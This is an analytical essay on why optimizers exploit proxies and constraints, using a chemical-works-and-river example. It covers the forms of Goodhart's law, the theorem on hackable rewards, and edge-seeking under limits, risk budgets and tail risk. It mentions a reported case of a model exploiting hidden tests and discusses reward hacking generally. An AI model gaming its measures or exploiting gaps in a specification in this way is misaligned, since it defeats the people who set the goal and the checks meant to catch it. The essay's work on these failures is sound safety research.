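Causal Goodhart happens when a measure is correlated with the goal but changing the measure does not change the goal. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella will not make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from the training of language models. Informative answers may tend to be long, so a model that has learned to imitate human ratings may rate long answers higher. Selecting answers by those ratings then produces longer answers that are no better.

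Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes the world outside the range in which the measure correlated with the goal. It often comes with little warning, because the measure works well until the optimization becomes strong.

Adversarial Goodhart happens when an agent deliberately manipulates the measure. The 2022 scaling-laws study described this as unlikely in its experiments because its models were too weak. In 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had used exploits to reveal hidden tests, which suggests that models are no longer too weak to do this.

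According to *Embedded Agency*, the four tend to appear in the order given here as optimization gets stronger, but dealing with the early ones does not necessarily deal with the rest.

A safety limit differs from a target because the planner gains nothing by pushing A below 10 mg/l. This removes some of the problem, as the river example shows. The last column is an inference because the four forms concern measures that somebody optimizes, whereas the planner only has to stay within a safety limit.

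| Form | How it could happen at the river | Effect of a proved limit on A |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The planner picks the site with the lowest measured A, which partly reflects lucky readings | Lucky readings stop mattering if the world model is right, but A is still a rough guide to the river's health |
| Causal | Old processes released A along with other pollutants, and a new process cuts A alone | None |
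| Extremal | At an output nobody has tried before, waste heat kills the fish although A is low | A stays within the familiar range, but heat and tonnage can leave it |
| Adversarial | A manager releases waste just after each water sample | The trick fails if the limit covers the concentration at all times, but tricks with unlisted variables still work |

A hard limit protects well against errors and extremes in the quantity it restricts, but it does not make that quantity a better measure of what people care about.

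How much damage this does depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the form depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. The strong form is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that very large gaps are rare but not negligible.

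### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy can be incomplete but harmless. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Otherwise, the two rewards are unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. When all the rooms are valued equally, leaving some out is safe as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than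 any single room included.

The main theorem is much more discouraging, because it shows that two non-constant rewards can be unhackable on a set of policies only if they rank all of those policies identically. It applies to any set that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set includes a policy whose action probabilities can all be adjusted slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The theorem holds because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of possible behaviour. Unless two rewards point in the same direction, some small change in behaviour increases one and decreases the other.

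Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help, because that set also contains an open set. But with a finite set of policies, unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward exist unless the policies' visit counts (how often they take each action in each situation) all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this exception to correct a small oversight in the original theorem.

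Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent reward hacking by limiting the possible policies or by controlling the optimization. Verification limits the policies, but the main theorem still applies if the certified set contains an open set of policies. In that case, any task objective that isn't constant and doesn't rank the certified policies exactly as people would is hackable. A planner that can only choose a whole number of tonnes from 0 to 100 has a finite set of options, so some harmless proxy exists. Tonnage isn't such a proxy, because the planner would choose 100 tonnes over 80 even if young fish die above 80.

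A hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. The definition counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite ways, including pairs that no search would find. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue it. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of an unhackable proxy clearly too restrictive. The theorem shows that a designer can almost never rule out hacking by carefully choosing what to leave out, but it gives no probability that hacking will occur.

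### Is it enough to rule out catastrophe?

If nobody can list everything of value, a specification could instead rule out only the worst outcomes. David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, takes this approach in the post *A list of core AI safety problems*. The specification would prohibit catastrophe and perhaps require a few bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water. This is meant to allow time to work on the harder problem of specifying what people value, and Dalrymple does not claim that it would produce a good future.

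In a 2024 online discussion of the framework, a critic told Dalrymple that most ways of staying below a catastrophe threshold might still be highly undesirable. Limiting the risk to one catastrophe in a thousand years, for example, does not limit how bad life could be in between. The critic also expected caution to bring paralysis, because if a system has to act safely under many candidate specifications when nobody knows which is right, no action may qualify. Or the system may lock the world into whichever path is least harmful under the specifications taken together, which could still be a bad one.

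Dalrymple agreed that the most likely failure is a system that does nothing, but replied that some valuable tasks are narrow enough to avoid it. For example, robots could install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly changing existing structures, and could talk to people only through a tightly structured script. Dalrymple proposed to prevent lock-in with an objective that penalizes unnecessary changes to the range of outcomes, with time-bounded utility functions as a fail-safe. The critic answered that people want many things the specification doesn't mention to remain likely, and that a system that avoids securing anything extra won't secure those either.

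The list also includes a cap on the score as a measure against excessive control. Suppose farms upstream of the chemical works also release substance A. A planner that maximizes the probability of keeping the river within its limit would do best to shut down the farms. But if its score stops rising at a probability of 98%, and the probability is already 98.5% with the farms running, shutting them down would not raise its score.

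The list also recommends penalizing departures from the status quo. Dalrymple notes that a system might then control people to make them behave as predicted under the status quo. The proposed remedy is a world model that makes no precise predictions about human behaviour, so that the best way to limit the departure is to leave people alone. A commenter asked how to define such a departure when everything a system does has countless knock-on effects, and the post gives no definition.

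The cap addresses part of the theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a proxy that always rises when a mentioned attribute does, whereas a capped score stops rising at the cap. Once the planner reaches the cap, it gains nothing by sacrificing drinking water. But the cap doesn't favour harmless plans over harmful ones that also reach it, and reaching it may already require a sacrifice.

Narrow tasks help because people can come close to listing everything that matters in them. The solar panel example names animals, buildings and conversation, and engineers who have installed panels could probably add most of what is missing. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* likewise relies on many narrow applications, and suggests using AI tools to find surprising consequences of a draft specification before anyone uses it. Such tools could have found the harm to the young fish, provided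 the model included them.

For catastrophes in general, the critic has the stronger argument. One commenter on Dalrymple's list suggests AI-generated persuasion that leaves everyone effectively insane. To specify that, someone would have to say which ways of changing a person's mind are acceptable. Dalrymple replies that the AI system would only offer proofs that its plans meet the specification, and would not argue with people about values. This removes one source of persuasion but doesn't define the catastrophe. Dalrymple also accepts that someone could still misuse the system by building a detailed model of how people respond to language.

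Paralysis is a safer failure than a gap in the specification. If the verifier can't establish that a plan is safe enough, the plan never leaves containment, and the result is a useless system. That becomes serious if somebody else deploys an unverified system in the meantime. Dalrymple lists this as a separate problem, and the proposed solution is an effectively global limit on computing power, with monitoring to enforce it.

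## Why do constrained optimizers settle at the edge of the certified set?

The planner at the chemical works chose 100 tonnes a day because more output always scored higher and only the limit on substance A stopped it. An optimizer ends up at a limit whenever going further would raise its score. This is dangerous because a plan at the limit leaves no room for errors in the world model.

### Corners and multipliers

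Suppose the works makes two products, x tonnes a day of one and y tonnes of the other. The river limit requires 0.1x + 0.05y ≤ 10, the loading dock can handle 150 tonnes a day, and profit is 3x + 2y. The possible plans form a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0), (50, 100) and (0, 150). From any point inside it, the planner can raise profit by making more of either product until it reaches an edge, then by moving along that edge toward higher profit until it reaches a corner. The best corner is (50, 100), where profit is 350, the river carries exactly 10 mg/l and the dock is full.

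This is a linear program because the objective and all the limits are linear. If the limits enclose a bounded region, at least one of the best solutions is at a corner.

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions cover curved objectives and limits as well. Suppose the planner maximizes U(x) subject to g(x) ≤ b. Under mild technical assumptions, the best x comes with a number λ ≥ 0, called the multiplier, such that

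∇U(x) = λ∇g(x) and λ(b − g(x)) = 0.

The second equation is called complementary slackness. The slack, b − g(x), is the unused part of the limit. Since the product of the multiplier and the slack is zero, either the slack is zero and the plan is on the edge, or the multiplier is zero.

The multiplier λ measures how much task performance would improve if the limit were slightly looser. With a single product, U = x and g = 0.1x, so the first equation gives λ = 10. Raising the limit from 10 to 11 mg/l would allow 10 more tonnes a day. Because λ is not zero, the slack must be zero, so the planner chooses 100 tonnes.

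The optimum lies inside the limit when reaching the limit would not improve the objective. If demand for the works' product is weak and profit peaks at 70 tonnes, the planner stops there. The river then carries 7 mg/l and the multiplier is zero. The true coefficient would have to be 43% higher than the model's before this plan broke the limit.

### How close do trained agents stay to their limits?

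Many AI agents learn to respect a limit through a multiplier, λ, that changes during training. The agent maximizes its reward minus λ times a cost, such as the number of times a robot enters a hazard zone. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes adjusting λ according to how far the agent violates the limit. In the basic version, λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls towards zero while the cost is below it. Training therefore gives the agent less and less incentive to reduce a cost that is already within the limit.

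In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. The table gives the final costs on the easiest level of four tasks, averaged over ten training runs. PPO is a standard learning algorithm that doesn't take the limit into account, while the other five methods are designed to stay within it.

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | P3O | FOCOPS | CRPO |
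|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 100.4 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 24.8 |
| Reacher Reach | 84.8 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 21.3 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 1,153.0 | 12.0 | 14.3 | 19.3 | 3.1 | 29.0 |
| Walker Pathway | 15.0 | 16.6 | 12.6 | 16.2 | 6.2 | 7.3 |

On Point Goal, where a robot has to reach targets scattered among hazards, all five methods finished within 0.2 of the limit. On Walker Pathway, even the agent that ignored the limit stayed below it, so the limit had little effect. Humanoid Velocity fits the theory less well, since four methods left a good part of their allowance unused. CRPO overshot the limit and earned the most reward of the five, which suggests that the others could have used the rest of the allowance but had not learned how. (The table omits two methods, one that subtracts the cost from the reward without using the limit and one that violated the limit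 on most tasks.)

An agent can reach the edge and still be bad at its task. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the training settings of PPO-Lagrangian on a block-pushing task, the agents' reward ranged from 4.7 to 81.2, but their cost stayed between 24.6 and 25.1. Even the agents that barely pushed the block used almost the whole allowance.

Agents can also violate the limit for much of their training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that a standard multiplier method violated the limit about 90% of the time while training on one simulated driving task. A better way of adjusting the multiplier reduced this to 50%. *SGPC* (2026) reports that costs oscillate around the limit under multiplier methods, and proposes a method that mostly keeps them below it.

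None of these agents had a proof of safety. The limits applied to average costs, so an agent that averages 24.9 can exceed 25 in individual episodes.

### What happens when the model is slightly wrong?

If the true coefficient at the river is 0.105 instead of 0.1, the 100-tonne plan produces 10.5 mg/l and exceeds the limit. A 90-tonne plan produces 9.45 mg/l and stays within it.

If the coefficient is equally likely to be too high or too low, half of all works planned at the edge break the limit. More precise measurements make the typical violation smaller but not rarer. Because each river has one true coefficient, the river at one of these works could be over the limit on all 30 days.

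Staying slightly inside the edge makes a violation much less likely. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%, the chance of exceeding the limit is 50% at 100 tonnes, about 15% at 95 and just over 1% at 90.

### The optimizer's curse

The odds get worse when the planner chooses among many options, because the option that looks best is often one that the model has overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. Its simplest example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each value without bias, with a standard deviation of 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is 0.85 too high.

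The effect shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation, which raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart.

A version of the optimizer's curse also applies to limits. Kim and Jang (2026) point out in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* that a rule that admits only options with an estimated cost within budget favours those with underestimated costs, even if every estimate is unbiased.

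Suppose the works can choose among 20 production methods, each of which would actually bring the river to 10.5 mg/l. The model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 mg/l. Any one method has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the limit, but there is a 97% chance that at least one will. The planner can then certify that method, even though it will break the limit.

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what was already known. For example, if similar production methods usually bring rivers to about 10.5 mg/l, the engineers should adjust an estimate of 9.9 upwards. This requires a reasonable idea of what is usual, which may be hard to get for a method that nobody has used.

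In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how badly selection can undermine a safety margin. They trained models to approximate slow simulators of two chemical plants and a water network, then had an optimizer choose the best design that each model accepted. On average, 37% to 51% of the chosen designs broke the real limit, depending on the system. Adding a margin that covered the model's error for about 90% of randomly drawn designs barely changed the failure rates, which were still 35% to 49%.

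A model could simply be less accurate near its limit, so the researchers also tested random designs that were as close to the edge as the chosen ones. In almost every run on the two chemical plants, the margin covered the chosen designs less often than the random ones, by 12 to 70 percentage points. In the worst run, it covered only 17% of the chosen designs.

This happens in a small example from the paper, where each design has two features, u and v, between 0 and 1, and is safe if u + v ≤ 1. The learned model does not use u and accepts any design with v ≤ 1, so its error is u. A margin of 0.9 covers this error for 90% of random designs and tightens the model's rule to v ≤ 0.1. But an optimizer that maximizes both features picks u = 1 and v = 0.1, which is unsafe. A margin of 0.99 fails too, because the optimizer then picks u = 1 and v = 0.01.

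### A precedent from structural engineering

Optimization can also create a weakness that ordinary designs don't have. A thin-walled column can buckle by bowing as a whole or by rippling in the plates of its flanges. An optimizer that minimizes weight removes material wherever there is strength to spare, until both kinds of buckling occur at the same load. The design is then at a corner, where the two buckling limits meet.

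According to *Mode Interaction in Structures*, van der Neut found that the two kinds of buckling can interact and make such a column sensitive to imperfections. Koiter developed a general theory of these interactions, and Thompson and Hunt developed one for buckling modes that coincide. In a standard case of Koiter's theory, the loss of strength grows with the two-thirds power of the imperfection's size, so an imperfection one-eighth as large still causes a quarter of the loss.

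Imperfections can greatly reduce the load a structure can carry. A lattice dome in Bucharest failed at about 40% of the load that theory predicted for a perfect dome, although this is evidence about imperfections in general, not about optimized designs.

In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues designed aluminium panels using optimization software based on linear buckling theory, then loaded five of them until they collapsed. In all five, the final failure involved significant interaction between buckling modes. A verifier that checked each buckling load separately and assumed a perfect panel could certify a design like this without accounting for this interaction.

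### What does it cost to stay away from the edge?

The simplest remedy is a safety margin. If the specification requires 9 mg/l instead of 10, the planner chooses 90 tonnes a day, and the limit of 10 holds as long as the true coefficient is no more than 11% above the model's. Each mg/l of margin lowers the planner's choice by 10 tonnes a day, which is the value of the multiplier.

The planner still goes to the edge, which is now at 9 mg/l. The margin protects against errors up to a certain size, but if young fish die above 8 mg/l, the planner's choice will still kill them. Trained agents behave similarly. When Tomilin and colleagues changed the cost limit from 25 to 15 or 35, PPO-Lagrangian adapted to the new limit. Lowering the limit reduced the agent's reward by much more than raising it by the same amount increased it.

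Agents that appear cautious may be at the edge of a constraint stricter than the real limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes 90 training runs that used a conservative inequality to keep the probability of a violation below 2%. In 82 of them, the agent ended up below 2% but gave up some reward. In two of the three environments, every agent had reached or passed the edge of the stricter inequality, so its distance from the real limit came entirely from the inequality. In the third, 22 of 30 agents stopped short of the stricter edge.

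Kim and Jang discuss making the margin proportional to the uncertainty of each estimate, so that poorly understood options need a larger margin. This reduces violations, but the operator has to choose the multiplier, and a margin of one standard deviation doesn't correspond to any stated probability of exceeding the budget.

Robust optimization uses the same idea as a sound overapproximation by requiring a plan to meet the limit for every value in a chosen uncertainty set. The plan is still at an edge, because it reaches exactly 10 mg/l in the worst case within that set. If the set for the coefficient stops at 0.105 and the true value is 0.108, the plan exceeds the limit.

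The required cut in output depends heavily on the shape of the set. Suppose ten pipes each add 1 mg/l to the river, give or take 0.1. To protect against all ten being high at once, engineers must cut output by 9%. If they assume that large errors rarely coincide, and use a ball-shaped set that excludes such cases, a cut of about 3% is enough. But if a dry summer raises all ten together after that smaller cut, the river reaches about 10.7 mg/l.

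Control barrier functions limit how fast a system may approach the edge. If a concentration c has a limit of 10 mg/l, for example, a rule might let it rise by no more than 0.5(10 − c) mg/l per day. That allows a rise of 1 mg/l per day at 8 mg/l, but only 0.1 at 9.8. If the model is right, c never passes 10. But a planner that gains from more output will use the full allowance, and starting from 8 mg/l it reaches 9.99 in ten days. The rule slows production changes near the limit, and it only works if the controls can always reduce emissions quickly enough. When these conditions hold, it keeps c within the limit from the start, whereas *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent relying on a learned multiplier may violate its limits while the multiplier is still adapting.

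These methods don't automatically account for the optimizer's tendency to pick designs where the model is wrong. Thind and colleagues raised the margin's coverage from 90% to 99% of random designs. With one type of model, this finally protected the chosen designs but made their scores 20% to 26% worse. With a neural network, coverage of the chosen designs still fell short by 3 to 23 percentage points.

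Their own solution is to test the margin on designs the optimizer has chosen. They set a maximum failure rate of 12% and accepted a margin only if at most 19 of 300 chosen designs failed in the simulator. They then tried 22 of the accepted margins on new tasks, and the highest failure rate was 5%. However, selecting and testing one margin took 1,800 simulator runs, and the guarantee covers only tasks like those in the test and the optimizer that produced the designs. A new optimizer would need new tests.

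## Does an optimizer use up the risk that a probabilistic bound allows?

An optimizer uses up the risk it is allowed whenever taking more risk raises its score. Under a probabilistic limit, the edge of the certified set is where the chance of a violation equals the permitted maximum. A planner goes to that edge for the same reason it went to 10 mg/l.

### Limits on probability and limits on average cost

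Few physical systems can stay within a limit with certainty. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, explain that some disturbance is usually large enough to push a system out of its safe region, so its users have to accept some risk and will want to cap it. A chance constraint is such a cap. It requires a plan x to stay within a limit b with at least a set probability:

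P(g(x, ω) ≤ b) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ω stands for everything random, and δ is the risk budget.

Suppose the highest concentration at the chemical works in a 30-day period is 0.1x mg/l, where x is output in tonnes a day, plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 mg/l. The specification requires a 99% chance of staying at or below 10 mg/l. Since 99% of errors are below 1.163 mg/l, the plan must satisfy 0.1x + 1.163 ≤ 10, and the planner chooses about 88.4 tonnes a day. The chance of a violation is then 1%, compared with about 0.003% at 80 tonnes, so the planner accepts over 300 times the risk for about a tenth more output.

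That 1% applies to each period separately. Over twelve independent periods, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11.4%, even if no substance A builds up in the river from one period to the next.

Researchers who train AI agents more often use a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward and a cost for every step, and a budget d. The agent looks for a policy that

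maximizes E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d.

The average cost limit of 25 for the robots in the previous section was a limit of this kind. Ono and colleagues object that such a limit bounds only the expected cost, not the probability of a violation. The two are equal if an episode has a cost of 1 when it contains any violation and 0 otherwise.

### Spending the budget by lottery

Sometimes no single plan uses the risk budget exactly, and the best policy chooses between plans at random. Suppose the chance of a violation must not exceed 1%. A slow production method yields 80 tonnes a day with no risk, and a fast one yields 100 tonnes with a 5% chance of a violation. The fast method alone would exceed the limit, but the planner can choose a method at random at the start of each period, with a 20% chance of picking the fast one. The chance of a violation is then 0.2 × 5% = 1%, and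 average output rises from 80 to 84 tonnes a day.

The same exchange works whenever a policy's risk is below the limit and a riskier policy has a higher expected reward. Mixing in a little of the riskier policy raises the expected reward, so a policy that leaves some of the allowed risk unused can't be the best one. The exception is when the policy that would be best without the limit already meets it.

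In a constrained Markov decision process, the number of constraints limits how much an optimal policy needs to randomize. This is a classical result, which *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) derives from theorems in Eitan Altman's 1999 book. With one constraint, the optimal policy is either deterministic or a mixture of two deterministic policies, as *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves for the problem it studies.

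The lottery meets the limit only on average over its draws. Once the draw selects the fast method, people downstream face a 5% risk that month. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) avoids this by imposing the limit again at every later point, given everything that has happened so far. At least one optimal policy then doesn't randomize. At the works, that policy would be to use the slow method, because a 5% risk after the draw would break the limit.

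### Leaving the worst cases unprotected

A bound on probability does not limit how bad a violation can be. When the works makes 88.4 tonnes a day, the concentration in the river averages about 10.2 mg/l in the periods when it exceeds the limit. Suppose the works could instead store its waste in a tank and make 150 tonnes a day. The river would normally carry 5 mg/l, but in any period the tank would have a 1% chance of bursting and raising the concentration to 400 mg/l. Both plans have a 1% chance of violation, so the planner would choose the tank for its higher output.

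Finance has a well-studied version of this problem. Value-at-risk is the loss that an investor will exceed with only a given probability α over a given period, and banks use it to cap risk. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) derives what an investor does under such a cap when maximizing expected utility, if final wealth may fall below a set floor with probability at most α. The model assumes a complete market, in which the investor can choose how much wealth to buy for each possible state of the world at a known price.

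In an invented example of this mechanism, an investor with $100 and logarithmic utility faces three possible outcomes, and the interest rate is zero. The value-at-risk limit requires the investor to end with at least $80 with 99% probability. The last column shows a different limit, described below.

| Outcome | Probability | Price now of $1 in this outcome | Wealth with no limit | Wealth with value-at-risk limit | Wealth with expected-loss limit |
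|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 81.0¢ | $111.1 | $106.3 | $105.7 |
| Bad | 9% | 16.2¢ | $55.6 | $80.0 | $80.0 |
| Worst | 1% | 2.8¢ | $35.7 | $34.2 | $51.4 |

A dollar in the worst outcome costs the most relative to that outcome's probability, because money is scarce then. An investor with no limit therefore buys the least wealth there. To meet the limit, the investor must raise wealth to $80 in the bad outcome, which costs about 44 cents for each percentage point of probability protected. Doing the same in the worst outcome would cost $1.24 for its single percentage point, and the limit doesn't require it. The investor pays for the increase in the bad outcome by cutting wealth in the other two. Wealth in the worst outcome falls from $35.7 without the limit to $34.2 with it.

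Basak and Shapiro prove this for a continuous range of states. If the limit binds, the investor insures the intermediate states and leaves the worst ones uninsured, up to a probability of exactly α. The uninsured states are the same whatever the investor's tastes or starting wealth. For a standard family of utility functions and price movements, the expected size of extreme losses is at least as great as without the limit. Before the end of the period, if markets have fallen but could still recover, the investor may also take more risk by holding more stocks than an investor with no limit, in the hope of getting back above the floor.

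Other researchers have questioned how far this finding applies to real markets. *Maximizing the Growth Rate under Risk Constraints* (2007) calls it heuristic and says it is more realistic to model traders as reassessing their risk continually than as meeting one limit at the end. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that allowing for sudden price jumps moves the investor towards insuring every state, which eases the problem.

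The problem is worse in one respect for the planner at the chemical works than for Basak and Shapiro's investor. The investor still wants wealth in the worst states and buys some, but the planner's task objective measures only tonnes, so it gives the planner no reason to prefer a river at 11 mg/l to one at 400 mg/l.

### Limiting the size of the loss

Basak and Shapiro propose instead to cap the present value of the investor's average shortfall below the floor, so that both the frequency and the size of losses count. In the table, a cap of 80 cents raises wealth in the worst outcome to $51.4 and lowers it by about 60 cents in the good one. They prove that this investor ends up with more in the worst states than an investor with no limit, though less than one who insures everything. They call controlling the average a first step, because a full remedy would control the whole distribution of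 losses.

The usual tail measure in safe reinforcement learning is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) use it to limit the tail of an agent's costs.

If the works had to keep the average of the worst 1% of periods at or below 10 mg/l, the planner would choose about 86.7 tonnes. That is only 1.7 tonnes less than before, and the tank would fail the test by a wide margin. But the planner would also use up the risk that this limit allows. A better tank, with about a 1 in 7,900 chance of bursting, would just meet the new limit, because the other periods in the worst 1% would bring the average down. If that tank burst, the river would still reach 400 mg/l.

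*On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures* (2020) raises a related objection. It finds that limits on value-at-risk and on expected shortfall can be equivalent for a company that optimizes an objective based only on its surplus. The company still ends up with nothing in the worst states. If every serious loss is total, a cap on the average loss can only make such losses rarer.

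Tail limits are also harder to compute with. An agent can normally plan by working backwards one step at a time, but *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) notes that CVaR depends on whole episodes and cannot be broken into single steps. Its method adds a variable to the state and has a convergence guarantee. Rare events also provide little data, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* reports that CVaR estimates become unstable when the permitted probability of violation is very small.

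In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (October 2026), Tetteh and Fleming measured how costly the worst episodes can be under a limit on average cost. They trained simulated robots with five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and ran each finished policy for 100 episodes. Average costs in the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit of 25. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average across all episodes, but one algorithm met it on the simplest task, with a mean cost of 19, and still averaged 139 in its worst episodes.

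Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint, some aimed directly at the tail. When the robots had to navigate among dense hazards, they stopped earning reward before their worst episodes came within the budget. On walking and running tasks with a speed limit, several methods controlled the tail and kept the reward. One method, which penalizes predicted tail costs, was safe in every training run on three of four tasks. Giving standard algorithms a lower cost target also worked in single runs.

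The researchers' explanation is that a method can control the tail only if the task allows episodes that are both safe and rewarding, and the agent finds them often enough. The evidence for this is weak. At least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task, and none did on any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the result. Most results also come from only three training runs.

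### Dividing a budget over steps and systems

To keep the risk for a whole year at 1%, an engineer has to divide that 1% among the twelve periods. The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, makes this possible without knowing how the periods are related:

P(at least one violation) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ₁₂

With an equal share of 0.083% per period, the planner must reduce output from 88.4 to about 84.3 tonnes.

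Equal shares of the allowed risk rarely give the best plan. Ono and Williams developed risk allocation, which lets the optimizer choose the shares as well as the plan. Ono and colleagues illustrate it with a racing car that must keep its chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. A good driver leaves a wide margin on the straight, where driving near the wall saves no time, and takes most of the risk at the corner, where it saves a lot. Some recent methods, such as the one in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), adjust the shares while the system runs.

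Allocating risk better also removes safety margin that nobody had planned. In a vehicle-control problem from *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), the permitted chance of failure was 3%. When this allowance was divided equally over time, the actual chance of failure was far lower, because much of the allowance went to moments when the vehicle was far from any boundary. Optimizing the division brought the actual chance very close to 3%. The method is meant to use the full allowance, but anyone who had relied on the unused part lost that protection. The optimizer also puts risk where it helps the task most, without regard to who is nearby. For a racing car, that may mean taking the most risk at a corner, which is the wrong allocation if spectators are standing there.

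The union bound itself can leave some risk unused. Ono and colleagues show that it is exact when no two violations can happen together. With independent violations and a 1% budget, the true risk is about 0.99%. But if one dry year would cause violations in all twelve periods, the true risk is only a twelfth of the budget.

Separate operators share no risk budget unless somebody creates one. If 100 works each run at a 1% risk of violation per month, they will cause an average of one violation a month, or twelve a year, even though every works has a valid certificate. If the works are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one violation in a given month. If a common cause such as a drought links them, the average is the same, but fewer months have violations and many rivers may fail in the same month.

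Operators can also change the risk they all face. In Basak and Shapiro's model of a whole market, investors with value-at-risk limits make prices more volatile when markets fall. *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, by Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, found in a related model that such investors tend to reduce volatility, although with undesirable effects in some cases.

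### Is a fully spent budget a failure?

If the people who set a 1% risk limit would be content for every works to run at it all the time, an operator is right to use all of the allowed risk, because unused risk is lost output. A limit written for human operators may not meet this condition. If managers had always stopped at 80 tonnes out of habit or fear of fines, the regulator would have seen a risk of 0.003% and might have thought the 1% limit was working. An optimizer would raise the risk to 1% without breaking any rule.

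The regulator also needs to know how much output the permitted risk allows. Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the works' output by only 3.8 tonnes a day. At the 1% limit, the last tonne of daily output adds about half a percentage point to the chance of a violation. By choosing that limit, the regulator has in effect valued one violation at about 64 days of the works' production, compared with about 530 days at a limit of 0.1%. If the regulator thinks a violation does more harm than 64 days' output is worth, the 1% limit is too loose, even if the planner keeps to it.

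A regulator who can put a value on the harm could subtract the expected harm from the planner's score. The planner would then stop short of the limit if taking more risk would add more expected harm than benefit. Ono and colleagues point out that a penalty alone doesn't guarantee any bound on the probability of a violation, so the regulator would also need to keep the limit.

A single probability bound cannot cover harms of very different sizes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention societal risk curves, which limit how often events of each size may occur. Such a curve could allow a slight excess of substance A once in eight years and a burst tank once in a million years. It would have to apply to all works together, and somebody would have to divide the allowed risk among them and reduce the shares whenever a new works opened.

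If the combined risk for 100 works had to stay at 1% a year, each could make about 78.5 tonnes a day. That is a modest reduction in output, but it requires each works to have a violation only once in 120,000 periods, or roughly 10,000 years. No regulator has records long enough to check that rate, so it depends entirely on the assumption that the errors are normally distributed, even at the extremes.

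## Can harm build up across compliant steps or arrive after the verified period?

Each guarantee for the chemical works covers 30 days, its verified horizon. A plan can keep the river within its limit for all 30 days and cause damage on day 31. A series of plans can also do damage that no single plan would, if each uses up a little of something the river needs.

Substance A could build up this way in the mud on the riverbed. Suppose the mud binds part of what the works releases, and each 30-day plan at 100 tonnes a day fills 2% of the mud's capacity. The water stays at 10 mg/l, so every certificate is true. After 50 periods, a little over four years, the mud is full and begins to release what it holds. The river then carries 12 mg/l even if the works closes.

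A longer horizon catches late damage but can still miss damage that builds up across plans. If the verifier followed the effects of one plan for a century, it would find only that 2% of the mud filled up.

### Why delay pays

Suppose the works can seal a third of its waste in drums and store them on the bank. Only two thirds of the waste then reaches the river, so the works can make 150 tonnes a day. Thin drums rust through after 40 days. Thick drums last for decades, but they take longer to seal, which limits output to 145 tonnes a day. Both kinds keep the river within its limit for 30 days, so the planner picks the thin ones for the higher output.

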